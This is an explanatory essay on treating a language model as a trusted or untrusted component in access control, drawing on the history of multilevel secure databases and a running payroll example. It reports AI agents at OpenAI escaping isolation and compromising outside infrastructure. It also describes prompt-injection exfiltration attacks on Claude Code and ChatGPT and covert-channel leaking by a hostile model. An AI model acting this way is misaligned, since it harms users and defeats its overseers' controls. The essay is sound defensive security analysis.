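# Should a language model be a trusted or an untrusted component in an access-control system?

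## What does it mean for a component to be trusted?

An access-control system controls who may read, change or use an organisation's data and services. Banks, hospitals and employers have relied on such systems for decades. Some now include a language model in them, so that people can ask it in ordinary language to look up records, summarise documents or make changes for them.

The operator is the organisation that runs the system and sets its rules. The requester is the person or program on whose behalf the system acts, and the access policy is the operator's rules about who may read, change or do what. A language model is a trusted component if the system's designer relies on it to uphold the policy. It is an untrusted component if the designer builds everything else so that the policy holds whatever the model does. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the builders of multilevel secure databases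 faced the same choice about the database engine, the software that stores data and answers queries. These databases held data of several sensitivity levels and served users with different clearances. Much of the vocabulary comes from these builders and from the operating-system designers before them.

Suppose a company keeps salaries, bank details, tax codes and absence notes in one database. An employee may read her own record. A manager may also read the salaries of the people who report to him, but not their bank details. Payroll officers may read every record, and may change someone's bank details once that person has asked in writing. All of them use the same payroll assistant, a language model connected to the database, and the right answer to "what does Priya earn?" depends on who asks.

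### Policy, reference monitor, trusted computing base

The word "policy" can mean two things, which the National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Database Management System Interpretation of the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1991) distinguished. The Center evaluated commercial computer systems for the US government, and this document explained how its criteria applied to databases. Its glossary defines a security policy as the set of laws, rules and practices by which an organisation protects its information, and a technical policy as the set of access rules that a computer enforces. For example, "Managers may see what their people earn" is security policy. The technical policy has to specify whether someone on secondment counts as one of the manager's people, and which table records this. A computer can enforce its technical policy perfectly and still disclose a salary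 that the operator meant to protect, because somebody translated the security policy into access rules badly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and five other institutions, lists verifying that translation among the open research problems for systems built on language models.

The classic design for enforcing a technical policy is the reference monitor, an idea that goes back to the Anderson report, a planning study of 1972. The National Computer Security Center restated it in terms general enough to fit a database. Take a set S of subjects, the active parties such as users and the programs that run for them. Take a set O of objects, the passive containers of information such as files and database rows. A policy P states which subjects may do what to which objects. A mechanism M that enforces P must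 then have three properties:

1. M mediates every access by subjects in S to objects in O.
2. M resists tampering.
3. M is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

In the payroll company, a database that checks every query lacks complete mediation if the nightly backup sits on an open file share. It lacks tamper resistance if employees can edit the table that records who manages whom. The mechanism must also be small, because a correct mechanism can be too complicated for anyone to establish that it is correct. A footnote in the 1991 document explains "small enough" as simple enough in organisation and complexity, and adds that the lower evaluation classes apply this requirement less strictly. The requirement seems hard to meet for a model with billions of learned parameters.

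The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware, firmware and software that enforces the policy. According to the National Computer Security Center, correct enforcement depends solely on the mechanisms inside the TCB and on what administrators enter, such as a user's clearance. Any component whose failure could break the policy is therefore part of the TCB. The payroll company's TCB includes the database's permission checks, the login service and the operating system that both run on. The table of managers is input from administrators, and one wrong entry in it would expose salaries even if every mechanism worked as designed.

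For agents, which are models that act through software tools, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor in the trusted computing base (TCB). Some systems also label data to record who may read it or how far to trust its source. In those systems, the labels and the mechanisms that carry them from inputs to outputs also belong in the TCB.

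### Trusted and trustworthy

In security engineering, calling a component "trusted" is closer to a warning than to praise, unlike in ordinary speech. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Ross Anderson (not the Anderson of the 1972 report), uses the US National Security Agency's definition, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In his example, an NSA employee is seen in an airport toilet selling key material to a Chinese diplomat. If nobody authorised the sale, the employee is trusted but not trustworthy. Anderson also notes looser corporate meanings, such as when a manager calls a system trusted because he won't lose his job if it fails, or because the company can insure it.

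Whether a component is trusted depends on the architecture, and an analyst can determine it by tracing which failures reach the data. Trustworthiness is a property of the component itself, established by testing, inspection or proof. If a vendor reports that its model refused 99 per cent of improper requests, that is evidence of trustworthiness, but the model remains in the trusted computing base (TCB), so the other one per cent matters. An operator who moves the model out of the TCB no longer needs the vendor's figure to defend the policy, but may still want it for other reasons.

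### The adversary test

A component is trusted if an adversary who controlled it could break the policy using all the access it actually has. Such a component is part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

The National Computer Security Center reached a similar view by considering how correctness is proved. It defines one part of a TCB as depending on another if the argument that the first is correct assumes, wholly or in part, that the second meets its specification. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this idea to models. It makes no assumptions about a model's behaviour or its resistance to manipulation, and it asks for a security argument that would hold across models. A designer who calls the payroll model untrusted should therefore be able to write out an argument that the policy holds without assuming that the model will refrain from any action.

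A model assumed to be hostile can attack anything it can reach, including the TCB, but the assumption gives it no new powers. For example, it cannot send email without a network connection. The position paper compares this to an operating-system kernel, which must safely handle arbitrary calls from a hostile process.

A model labelled "untrusted" can still be part of the trusted computing base (TCB). A diagram of the payroll assistant might mark the model as untrusted and the database, with its permission checks, as trusted. But if the assistant logs in under a single service account that may read every record, the permission checks pass every query because the account is authorised. The model then writes its answer straight to the requester's screen. A hostile model could therefore show the finance director's salary to an employee who asked about her holiday balance, even though the database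 and its checks worked correctly. The model became part of the TCB when somebody issued that credential. Database builders had already met this pattern in the trusted subject, a program allowed to read and write at several sensitivity levels at once. Where the National Computer Security Center evaluated a TCB part by part, it required each part to include its own trusted subjects.

Adding a gate does not help if the model has a way round it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work for a Chinese security company, make the general point in *From Intent to Execution Grant* that a decision to allow an action does not by itself establish that execution depends on the decision. Specifying the check cannot ensure that every path to the protected effect runs through it, because that depends on how the system is deployed. For example, a payroll gate might approve or deny every request correctly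 and still fail to protect the database if the assistant can read the database password in a configuration file.

Even a careful design can contain this mismatch. In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose a control layer between agents and the machines they act on. They place the policy engine, permission checks, sandbox controls and audit system inside the TCB, and leave language models, summarisers and heuristic classifiers outside. But they concede that some policy evaluations, such as deciding how sensitive a piece of data is, may depend on those classifiers, and that only the system's handling of the result is deterministic, not the classifier itself. If a hostile classifier marks the salary table "public", the policy engine will apply its rules correctly and release the table every time. The design denies by default in ambiguous cases, partly by using confidence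 thresholds, but a hostile classifier can report high confidence in a false label, so it is part of the TCB for any rule that depends on its output.

### Four places for the model

The payroll company could let the model decide access. A small program would give the model the requester's identity, the question and the written policy, and would fetch the record only if the model replied "allow". A hostile model could allow every request, so enforcing the policy depends entirely on the model, even though it never touches the database. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that this design makes the TCB probabilistic. Engineers can in principle verify a conventional check against a precise specification, but a model that judges requests or writes the policy has no formal specification of which actions it should allow under which histories.

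The company could instead let the model read everything through the broad service account and rely on it to withhold what the requester may not see. The policy then depends on the model. A filter that scans each answer for figures that look like other people's salaries would catch careless disclosures, but the model would remain in the TCB because a hostile model could still use covert channels. These are ways of passing information through something not meant to carry it, such as timing or the choice of answer. For example, in a reply that discusses only holiday balances, the model could open with "Certainly" if a colleague earns 64,000 or more and with "Of course" if she earns less. Each choice of that kind carries one bit, and seven bits are enough to place any salary below 128,000 within a band of one thousand.

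If the model has only the requester's rights, enforcing the rule about which records an employee may read no longer depends on the model. The assistant opens its database connection in the employee's name and the database applies the employee's permissions, so a hostile model that queries the finance director's salary gets nothing. This holds only if nothing carries over between requesters. If an assistant keeps notes from a payroll officer's session and consults them in the next employee's conversation, it can again read information that employee may not see, and enforcement depends on the model withholding it. The model must also have no way to send data elsewhere on its own, or it could send the employee's record to somebody outside the company.

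Limiting a model to the requester's rights still does not protect the requester from the model. A payroll officer may change bank details, so a model acting in her name may change them too. The company requires the account holder to ask for the change in writing first, but the database does not check this. The company already relied on the officer to follow that rule, and now it relies on the model as well.

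Finally, the model could draft rules or labels in advance and handle no live requests. It might read the staff handbook and propose database permissions, or go through old documents and mark each one "all staff", "managers" or "payroll only". If drafts take effect unread, a hostile model could mark the bonus file "all staff", and the reference monitor would then let every employee read it. If somebody reviews them, the policy depends on the reviewer, and the model is outside the TCB only to the extent that the reviewer would catch a draft written to deceive, which is hard for a person with thousands of labels to approve. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats allowing for human error as a separate design principle, because administrators misconfigure policies and users approve prompts they have not understood.

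### Who the adversary might be

An operator choosing defences has to consider who might control the model, even though the test does not depend on it. The simplest adversary is a requester who wants more access than he is allowed. He has a genuine account and types directly to the model. He can claim to be a manager, rephrase a refused question or ask for an answer in code. He knows what he is after and can see at once whether he got it.

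A third party needs no account to plant instructions in something the assistant will read later, such as an emailed sick note or the reference line of a bank transfer. This is prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that makes the model follow someone other than its operator or requester. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that it works because a language model processes instructions and data as a single stream of tokens, with nothing at the source to keep them apart.

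One of the real attacks analysed was on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An instruction hidden in a code file told the agent to read secrets such as access keys from a configuration file and send them out with "ping", a command that tests whether a host is reachable. Claude Code required human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not before ping. Ping looks up a host's name before contacting it, and this lookup carried the secret to the attacker's server. In another attack, planted text reached the memory feature of the ChatGPT app for macOS. The app then sent all of the user's later conversations to an attacker inside the addresses of invisible images. In such cases, the requester is the victim, and the attacker uses her access rights.

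The third party and the greedy requester both influence the model through its input, but a faulty or backdoored model can misbehave without either of them. Training may have left it with a defect or an aim that nobody intended, or someone may have trained in a behaviour that a particular trigger activates. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents compromised systems without direction from an external attacker. The agents were pursuing evaluation tasks with some model-level safeguards disabled. They used a shared package service to communicate between runs that were meant to be isolated and to get past network restrictions. They then compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

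Defences that work against one of these adversaries may do nothing about another. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents helps against planted text but does not remove a backdoor. Restricting the model to structured database fields gives outsiders fewer ways to attack, provided that they cannot write to those fields, but it does not stop an employee from asking for a colleague's pay. The adversaries can also work together. For example, an employee who knows the trigger of a backdoored model is well placed to receive what it leaks through a covert channel. Putting the model outside the TCB is attractive because none of these adversaries can then use it to violate the policy.

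### Secrecy and integrity

A component can also be trusted for secrecy without being trusted for integrity, or vice versa. Secrecy concerns who can learn something, while integrity concerns who can change it and whether data and actions come from a source entitled to produce them. An attacker who controlled an assistant with read-only access to every payroll record could leak all of the records but not alter them. If the model instead read only published tax tables and wrote the rates into the payroll database, the attacker would find no secrets to leak but could enter wrong rates and leave the entire staff underpaid.

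Labels also divide into secrecy and integrity. A secrecy label on a salary record might be "employee, manager, payroll". An integrity label on an emailed request to change a bank account would be "outside source", since anyone could have written the email. Both kinds of label need exceptions, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* distinguishes the two. Declassification, also called a release decision, lets specified sensitive information go to someone its label excludes. Endorsement lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. A payroll officer makes a release decision when she sends a salary letter to an employee's mortgage lender. She endorses the emailed request if she phones the employee to confirm the new account number. If a company used the model only to confirm account numbers, it would be trusting the model for integrity but could still keep it out of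 the TCB for secrecy.

| Role of the payroll model | Does secrecy depend on it? | Does integrity depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decides access | Yes, for every record it can open to a requester | Yes, if it also rules on changes |
| Reads everything and withholds | Yes | Not for the stored records, if its account is read-only; its answers may still be false |
| Works with the requester's rights only | Not for records closed to the requester; yes for the requester's own data if the model has an outlet | Yes, for any change that the requester may make |
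| Drafts rules or labels | Yes, unless review would catch a hostile draft | Yes, on the same condition |

Multilevel database builders worked mostly on keeping data secret, and the National Computer Security Center's 1991 document particularly emphasizes preventing disclosure. The builders' experience is therefore a better guide to what a model might leak than to what it might change.

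## What did it cost to trust the database engine?

Builders who trusted the database engine got a fast database that could label every row, but they had less assurance of its security. Evaluators had to examine the engine together with the operating system beneath it, and the two leading commercial products aimed only for the third of six evaluation classes.

### One engine for every level

In a multilevel system, a label usually combines a level, such as secret, with a set of categories, such as NATO or nuclear. A label with level l₁ and categories C₁ dominates a label with level l₂ and categories C₂ if l₁ is at least as high as l₂ and C₁ contains everything in C₂. Most of these systems followed the Bell-LaPadula model, in which a program may read an object only if the program's label dominates the object's, and may write to an object only if the object's label dominates the program's. The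 write rule, called "no write-down", stops a program that has read secret data from copying it into an unclassified file, whether by mistake or because someone planted hostile code in the program.

Secure operating systems applied these rules to whole files, but a database may need them applied to each row. Polk and Bassham's *Security Issues in the Database Language SQL*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a hospital table that lists patients and their diseases. Rows about patients who are under police guard or have confidential diseases carry a high label, and the other rows carry a low one. A user with low clearance may see only the low rows. An engine that serves every user must read high rows for some users and write replies to users with low clearance, which the rule against writing down forbids.

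The trusted-subject design exempts the engine from that rule so it can work at several levels at once. The operating system stores the entire table in files that carry the system's highest label. The engine keeps a label on each row, and the designer relies on the engine to return only the rows that the requester's clearance covers.

The operating system grants this exemption to a process as a privilege. James O'Connor, who worked on a commercial multilevel engine called Trusted RUBIX, described several such privileges in a 1994 workshop paper (in *Research Directions in Database Security VI*, edited by Notargiacomo, 1995). One version of UNIX had separate privileges for reading above a process's level, writing below it and changing the level itself. Other systems could limit a process's exemption to a range of levels. The operating system did not check what the engine did within its exemption,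 so if a fault in the engine's row filter sent a guarded patient's record to a user with low clearance, the reply would still go through.

### Evaluating a system in parts

The US government graded secure products in six classes, from lowest to highest C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. The vendor of a database engine usually built it on another company's operating system, which the National Computer Security Center might already have evaluated. The Center's 1991 document on trusted databases set out when evaluators could avoid repeating that work, in a procedure called evaluation by parts.

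The procedure divides the trusted computing base (TCB) into layers. Each layer enforces an access policy on its own objects and must have the three properties of a reference monitor, but an upper layer may build on a lower one instead of directly on hardware. Evaluation by parts also requires six conditions:

1. The developer identifies the hardware, firmware and software in each layer, along with its subjects and objects. No object may belong to two layers.
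2. The developer divides the system's policy among the layers, so that an evaluator can trace every rule to the place that enforces it.
3. Each layer contains all the subjects that are trusted with respect to its own policy.
4. The developer states which layers depend on which, and the dependencies do not run in a circle.
5. Each layer runs in a protected domain that only it, and possibly the layers beneath it, can modify.
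6. The lower layers provide what the upper ones need to show that nobody can bypass them or tamper with them, and that analysts can check them completely.

Suppose an operating system controls access to files by label, and a database engine on top adds rules about which users may open which tables. Every engine process runs at a single level, with no exemption from the label rules. Testers have already established, with the confidence the target class requires, that no ordinary process can subvert the operating system. The engine consists entirely of ordinary processes, so it cannot subvert the operating system either. The evaluators can therefore limit new penetration tests to the engine and need not search the operating system for covert channels again.

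Some work remains because certain requirements apply to the whole system. For example, the login and audit mechanisms of the two layers must fit together. The Center also assigned a class only to the complete system, although evaluators could refer back to their analysis of each part.

If some of the engine's processes are exempt from the operating system's rules, the third condition fails, because a subject trusted with respect to the operating system's policy now sits outside the operating system. The earlier tests covered ordinary processes, so they do not show what an exempt one could do. According to the Center, evaluators cannot predict the effect on the operating system by examining only the trusted subject and the interface it uses. They have to assess both layers together.

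O'Connor explained that a trusted subject and an operating system can together create information flows that analysis of the trusted subject alone would miss. For example, an operating system might stop secret processes from locking unclassified files, so that nobody can signal by making an unclassified process wait. Its designers could then reasonably leave lock delays out of their covert-channel analysis. But if a database engine exempt from that rule locks an unclassified file while it answers a secret query, an unclassified process can notice the delay, even though the engine's code and the operating system's each look harmless when examined alone.

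The Center wrote that evaluators could often save significant effort by reusing earlier work. It considered the local analysis of the operating system, such as how it handles labels, a reasonable candidate for reuse. But evaluators could estimate the saving only by looking at the particular implementation, so a vendor had to commit to a design without knowing how much evaluation it would require.

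O'Connor pointed out that a developer can restore the six conditions by redrawing the layers. If a process in one layer is exempt from the policy of the layer below, the developer merges the two layers and gives the combined layer both policies. The trusted subject then belongs to the layer whose rules it may break. If the exemption reaches several layers down, the developer must merge all the layers in between. The merged layer must stay simple enough to analyse, which becomes harder as it grows.

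### Sandhu's case for narrow exemptions

Sandhu (1991) reported in *Evaluation by Parts of Trusted Database Management Systems* that the Center's conclusion dismayed many vendors, evaluators and researchers. He objected that the document treated the addition of any trusted process as an "arbitrary alteration of a previously evaluated TCB". He wrote that, in practice, trusted subjects perform very specific tasks and need very specific exemptions. How much of the evaluation to repeat should depend on what the engine needs and how closely the operating system can meet those needs.

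He compared two imaginary operating systems. One has a single all-or-nothing privilege, like the UNIX super-user's, which removes every constraint from a process and exposes the operating system's own data structures to it. The other can exempt a process from the no-write-down rule for individual files.

Sandhu also imagined two engines. The first runs as a single trusted subject, so by definition, he noted, it can leak its most sensitive information to the users with the lowest clearance at "essentially instantaneous speed". It needs no covert channel because it can put the secret rows in its reply. The second runs an untrusted process at each level, plus one trusted process that synchronises the two-phase commit. In a two-phase commit, several processes first report whether they can complete a transaction, and then all complete it or all abandon it. The trusted process has to communicate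 across levels, but it can do its job by handling these reports and outcomes without reading any patient's record.

He ranked the four combinations by how much analysis of the whole system they should require:

| Analysis required | Database engine | Operating system's privileges |
|---|---|---|
| Most | One trusted subject | All or nothing |
| Second | Untrusted except for commits | All or nothing |
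| Third | One trusted subject | Separate exemptions for individual files |
| Least | Untrusted except for commits | Separate exemptions for individual files |

Sandhu expected the effort to differ by an order of magnitude between the top and bottom rows. He based this on intuition and called for systematic analysis to test it.

Surprisingly, the middle rows put the engine with the most restricted trusted code above the engine that is trusted with everything. Sandhu did not explain this order, but the privileges may explain why. Under an all-or-nothing privilege, even the small commit process can corrupt the operating system, so evaluators must consider that possibility. With separate exemptions, a fully trusted engine can misuse only the files it has an exemption for, though those files contain the entire database. The ranking therefore measures how much evaluators would have to recheck,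 and a combination can rank well even if it allows the engine to leak every row.

Sandhu also wanted the government to change its criteria. The criteria did not grade an operating system on how easy its privileges made it to evaluate trusted engines, so a buyer could not tell which operating system would be the better base.

O'Connor applied the idea of a small exemption to a whole engine. In his design, the bottom layer contains the operating system's TCB and the least database code that can enforce labels on rows while keeping the main benefits of a trusted engine. A second layer adds discretionary rules, which are permissions that users may pass on to others. The rest of the engine is untrusted code above both layers. Only the bottom layer can break the label rules, so only that layer needs to be searched for covert channels across the engine and operating system together.

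The design had its own drawbacks. It needed at least four protection domains, and O'Connor expected each crossing between them to slow the database. It also ruled out some functions. If the code that interprets SQL, the standard database query language, sits outside the bottom layer, the engine cannot run a stored SQL procedure that is exempt from the label rules. O'Connor was still building a prototype and had no performance figures. He also could not say how much evaluation work the design would save, because three years after Sandhu's note there was still no theory for calculating it in advance.

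### Why builders chose the trusted engine anyway

Before the Center's 1991 document, at least one builder believed that a trusted engine could have the highest assurance and still move easily between operating systems. Wilson (1989), in *A security policy for an A1 DBMS (a trusted subject)*, wrote a two-part policy for an engine at the defence contractor TRW. One part listed what any operating system must provide to host the engine, and the other covered the engine itself. Wilson argued that evaluators could assess the engine on each operating system without evaluating that operating system again. He also defended the trusted-subject approach against the Hinke-Schaefer design, in which the operating system enforces the label rules on an untrusted engine.

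The Center later took the opposite view on evaluation. Evaluators could learn from Wilson's list what the engine needs from an operating system. They would also need to know what an exempt engine could do to that system, which they could not determine from a list of requirements.

Other reasons for trusting the engine were more practical. O'Connor considered the design faster, more flexible, and easier to build and use. One trusted engine can serve every level, whereas an engine confined by the operating system needs a separate process for each. A trusted engine can keep rows of different levels together, whereas a confined engine has to read a separate file for each level the requester may see. A trusted engine can also use its own file system, designed for database work. Its administrators can back up or load the whole database at once, and they can lower the label on a piece of information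 when the operator decides to release it.

A trusted engine can also check consistency across levels. In another paper in Notargiacomo's proceedings, Marvin Schaefer and Sandra Wade considered a vehicle whose record is referred to by a more sensitive record of a planned operation. If a user with low clearance deletes the vehicle's record, the plan refers to something that no longer exists. If the engine refuses the deletion, an adversary can try to delete one vehicle after another and learn which ones are in use. An engine that sees only the low level cannot detect the conflict. Schaefer and Wade suggested an engine with a complete view could record such violations in a log at the database's highest level, where cleared staff could deal with them.

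Fine-grained labels gave builders another reason to trust the database engine. The government's criteria suggested that a system support at least eight levels and 256 categories. Polk and Bassham observed that a design with a separate file for every label would need an unmanageable number of files. A label combines one level with any set of categories, so eight levels and 256 categories allow about 10⁷⁸ labels. Operators would use only a tiny fraction of these, but even eight levels and ten categories allow 8,192. The engine could enforce the categories itself and leave only the levels to the operating system, but it would again be a trusted component.

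Letting the engine see the whole database made these functions possible, but it also limited the engine's assurance. Schaefer and Wade warned that such an engine might not qualify for class B2 or above. It would appear to violate least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. It would also make the TCB larger than necessary and might open serious covert channels. They thought developers could make a credible case for such an engine at B1, provided they could analyse and confine it adequately.

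### What the vendors sold

Oracle and Informix both designed products for B1, the lowest class that requires labels. Keith Muschalek, a US Army captain, compared them in his master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Mandatory Security Policy Enforcement in Commercial Off the Shelf Database Management System* (Muschalek, 1994). He checked the manuals for Trusted Oracle 7 and Informix OnLine/Secure 5.0 against the B1 requirements for labels and the rules based on them. The official evaluation reports were not yet available, although Trusted Oracle had been on sale for about two years and the Informix product for about one. His thesis is good evidence of how the vendors designed and described their products, but it cannot show that either product met the B1 requirements.

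Both products followed the Bell-LaPadula model, which lets a program write to an object with a higher label, but they normally required the labels to match. In both, trusted subjects could also write to objects with lower labels, and administrators could give individual users privileges to read or write above their level. An operator who used these privileges had to rely on those users as well as on the engine.

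Trusted Oracle had two modes, one using the trusted-subject design and the other using its main alternative. Oracle described the "DBMS MAC" mode as a trusted-subject architecture. MAC stands for mandatory access control, the enforcement of label rules that users cannot waive. In this mode, a single database held data of every level, and the engine ran at the highest label in the database, with privileges to bypass selected operating system checks. The operating system still controlled access to files, while the engine controlled access to tables, views and other database objects.

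In "OS MAC" mode, the customer created a separate database for each label, and the operating system made every label-based decision. Users could still work with what looked like one multilevel table, because the databases contained tables with identical names and columns. Muschalek reported that this mode suited only customers with few levels. Oracle's customers could choose whether to trust the engine, but those with many labels had little practical alternative to trusting it.

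Both modes limited where customers could run the product. Standard Oracle 7 ran on more than 88 computing platforms, while the trusted version supported only two operating systems, DEC's SEVMS and Hewlett-Packard's HP-UX BLS. Oracle planned to support more as hardware and operating-system vendors released suitable secure systems.

Customers also had to take much of the engine's behaviour on faith. Trusted Oracle's background processes wrote the database's data files and logs, but Muschalek could not tell from the documentation at what sensitivity level they ran, or whether they had a label at all. Government evaluators had the vendor's cooperation and could inspect source code and proprietary documents, so a customer who trusted the engine was also trusting the evaluators' judgement.

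### What carries over to a language model

A payroll assistant that reads every record through one service account is in the same position as Sandhu's fully trusted engine. It can leak data through its ordinary replies, so a designer who looks only for covert channels will miss the easiest way for data to leak. The problem with earlier evaluations also applies, because a database vendor's evidence that no account can read beyond its permissions does not cover what an assistant passes on from an account that may read everything. The company has to assess the assistant and the database together and reconsider that assessment whenever it replaces the model.

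Narrow exemptions also work, in part, for language models. If the assistant only answers questions about pay, the company can remove bank details from the service account's permissions, so that even a hostile model cannot disclose them. The designs that confined trust to a small piece of code are harder to copy. O'Connor could separate the code that enforces labels on rows from the code that interprets queries, but a model that reads all the salaries and decides what to say interprets the question and withholds the forbidden figures in the same computation. The company can move the withholding into a small, separate program, but then it is no longer relying on the model for it.

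The biggest difference is in the evidence a designer could gather. Database engines could run to hundreds of thousands of lines of code, so evaluators at B1 could hardly claim to have analysed one completely. But the central rule was precise, because a requester's label either dominates a row's label or does not. Evaluators could read the code that made the comparison, test it on chosen pairs of labels and treat any wrong answer as a fault.

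A precise specification can also be wrong, but people can find the mistake and correct it. The 1989 SQL standard let users who could change or delete rows attach conditions to those commands, even if they had no permission to read the data. Polk and Bassham explain that users could use this to find out whether a record with particular values existed. In the payroll company, a clerk who may update tax codes but not read salaries could ask the engine to update Priya's code only if she earns more than 64,000, and then see whether anything changed. An erratum corrected the rule, and the 1992 standard included the correction, so every vendor could check its engine against it. If a payroll model answers the clerk's probing questions, its developer can train it on more examples of refusal, but the model has no equivalent rule to correct, and the developer has no specification to check the result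 against.

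## How far could an untrusted database engine be contained?

Builders who wanted a higher class than B1 tried to keep the engine out of the trusted computing base (TCB). They assumed that the engine might be faulty or hostile, and had a small trusted part enforce the label rules. Running a separate engine for each level, or copying low data upward, could enforce those rules even against a hostile engine, because an engine that served users with low clearance never read secret data. The integrity lock checked what the engine returned but let one engine read everything, so a hostile engine could still leak secrets.

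*Performance study of a COTS Distributed DBMS adapted for multilevel security* (Garuba, 2004) traces the interest in these designs to a study group that the US Air Force organised at Woods Hole in 1982. The group proposed writing a trusted engine from scratch in the long term and looked for ways to reuse ordinary engines in the near term.

### One engine for each level

Hinke and Schaefer proposed one such design in 1975. Chong and van der Meyden (2018), in *Using Architecture to Reason About Information Security*, describe a version with two levels, each with its own users, engine and files. Users deal only with the engine at their own level, which keeps its data in that level's files. The high engine may also read the low files, but there is no other link between the levels. A trusted operating system enforces these restrictions, so neither engine has to be trusted to enforce the label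 rules.

To state the guarantee precisely, Chong and van der Meyden write an architecture as a pair (D, ↣), where D is the set of parts and u ↣ v means that information may flow from u to v. A system complies if each part's observations depend only on actions that the arrows allow to reach it. In this design, no chain of arrows leads from high to low, so if the low users and engine do the same things in two runs, the low users must observe the same things in both, even if the high users and engine act differently. This holds whatever code the engines contain. A hostile high engine can give its own users wrong answers, but it cannot pass a secret to a low user.

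The definition does not cover how long a user waits for an observation, so a system that meets it could still leak information through delays. For example, a high engine that locks low rows while reading them can signal through lock delays, just as a trusted engine can. Garuba reports that researchers proposed keeping an older version of low data for high readers so that they need no lock. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes such channels as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so builders who confined the engine still had to search the operating system for covert channels.

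The most ambitious design of this kind was SeaView, which aimed for A1, the highest class. *Views for Multilevel Database Security* (Denning, Akl and colleagues, 1987) described an early version that put only the essential label rules in the reference monitor and ran most of the database system, including the query interpreter, above it. A user could work with a table containing values of several levels, but each file in which the system stored the data held only one level. According to Garuba, the operating system beneath the prototype compared labels whenever a process tried to bring a stored object into its memory, and hardware blocked access to anything else.

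Hiding records from users with lower clearance could leave a table with duplicate entries. In an example from Denning and colleagues, flights to Iran are top secret and other flights are secret. A user cleared only for secret tries to add a flight under a number that a top-secret flight already uses. An ordinary database would refuse the duplicate, and the refusal would reveal the hidden flight. SeaView's designers instead accepted the new record and made the security label part of the key that identifies it, an approach they called polyinstantiation. A user cleared for top secret then sees two flights with the same number and has to work out what each one means.

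Splitting tables by level also took a lot of work. Garuba sets out SeaView's original method for a table with n columns and four levels:

1. The system splits the table into n narrower ones. One holds only the key, and each of the others holds the key and one other column.
2. It splits each of these by level, which gives 4n tables.
3. It splits all but the four key-only tables again, into at most four each, to allow for polyinstantiation.

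A table with n columns can become at most 4 + 4(4n − 4), or 16n − 12, stored tables. A payroll table with columns for employee number, name, salary, bank account and tax code could become 68. The system has to rejoin the relevant tables to answer a query. Garuba cites an analysis by Jajodia and Sandhu, who found that the method created unnecessary tables and that the repeated joins could produce rows that were not in the original table.

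A separate engine for each label can also be expensive. In *Secure DBMS*, a Harris Corporation study for the US Air Force, Wormington and Giesler (1981) placed a hardware filter between a shared database and several ordinary engines. Each engine ran on its own processor and served users with the same access category, and the filter controlled what each engine could read and write. The processors made up most of the purchase cost, which was the main obstacle for systems with 16 or more categories. They expected a suitable processor to cost less than $40,000 within five years.

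Cheaper hardware helps, but the payroll company's rules need many labels. Each employee may read her own record, so a company with 1,000 employees would need at least 1,000 labels to enforce that rule by separation alone.

Some functions still need trusted code. Denning and colleagues planned to use trusted processes above the reference monitor to handle labels that depend on a record's contents and to sanitise data before release. Wormington and Giesler's design needed at least one trusted processor to lower labels, and they considered its software and users the main remaining threat to the label rules. Confining the engine also does not correct badly chosen labels. If the total weight of a cargo is top secret but the weight of one item and the number of items are both secret, a user cleared for secret can multiply them to get the total.

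### Copies of the lower levels

The US Naval Research Laboratory avoided the joins by copying data upward. *Achieving Database Security Through Data Replication* (Kang, Froscher and colleagues, 1994) describes its prototype, SINTRA. Each level has its own computer running an unmodified Oracle database, which holds that level's data and a copy of all data from lower levels. Suppose the payroll company assigns its staff directory, salaries and bank details to three ascending levels. One computer would hold only the directory, another the directory and salaries, and another all three.

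A trusted front end checks a user's level at login and connects her to the computer for that level, which holds everything she may read. Kang and colleagues also considered a design without copies, in which a high engine would request low data from a low engine as needed. They rejected this for high-assurance systems because the requests carry information downward. For example, a hostile engine that knew a salary could encode it in the names it looked up in the directory.

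SINTRA's difficulty was keeping the copies consistent. When a user's transaction succeeds, software called the global scheduler removes the read commands and sends the changes to the next level up. The higher engine must apply the changes in the same order as the lower one. Suppose Priya earns 60,000 and receives a 5 per cent rise, then a supplement of 1,000. Her new salary is 64,000. If the bank-details computer applied the supplement first, its copy would show 64,050.

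Even this upward traffic needs some downward communication, because the low computer keeps each change until the higher one acknowledges it, so that a crash does not lose it. A hostile program on the higher computer could signal to the low one by acknowledging some changes quickly and others slowly. Kang and colleagues identified this timing channel and referred to a separate paper for possible solutions.

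High users also must not change their copies of low data, because the copies would no longer match the originals. A program on each database computer therefore rewrites commands before Oracle receives them. If a high user asks to delete every row that meets a condition, the program limits the deletion to rows at her own level. This program runs on the untrusted side. If it fails, it can corrupt the high copy, but it cannot send high data to low users.

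Kang and colleagues expected the system to reach class B3, the second highest, because the front end's operating system had that rating and very little new code needed to be trusted. They did not report an evaluation of the complete system. They had finished the scheduler and the program that rewrites commands, but were still building the recovery mechanism. They based their claim of good performance on preliminary analysis and simulation. The design needed more hardware than running separate engines on one operating system, and Garuba considered it impractical for many security levels.

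SINTRA enforced the label rules without trusting Oracle, but it trusted Oracle to enforce the discretionary rules. Unless each team in the payroll company had its own label, the database engine would have to enforce the rule that a manager may see only his own people's salaries, and a hostile engine on the salary computer could show any manager any salary.

### The integrity lock

Graubart (1984), in *The Integrity-Lock Approach to Secure Database Management*, offered a "near-term" solution that kept a single off-the-shelf engine and used encryption to reduce the amount of trusted code. It works as follows:

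1. When a user stores a row, a trusted filter attaches a label and computes a cryptographic checksum over the data and the label. Only the filter has the key needed to produce a valid checksum, which acts as a seal.
2. The untrusted engine stores the row, the label and the seal. It can read the data, because it needs to search it.
3. When a user asks a question, the engine searches the whole database and returns rows to the filter.
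4. The filter checks each seal and passes on only the rows that the user's clearance covers.

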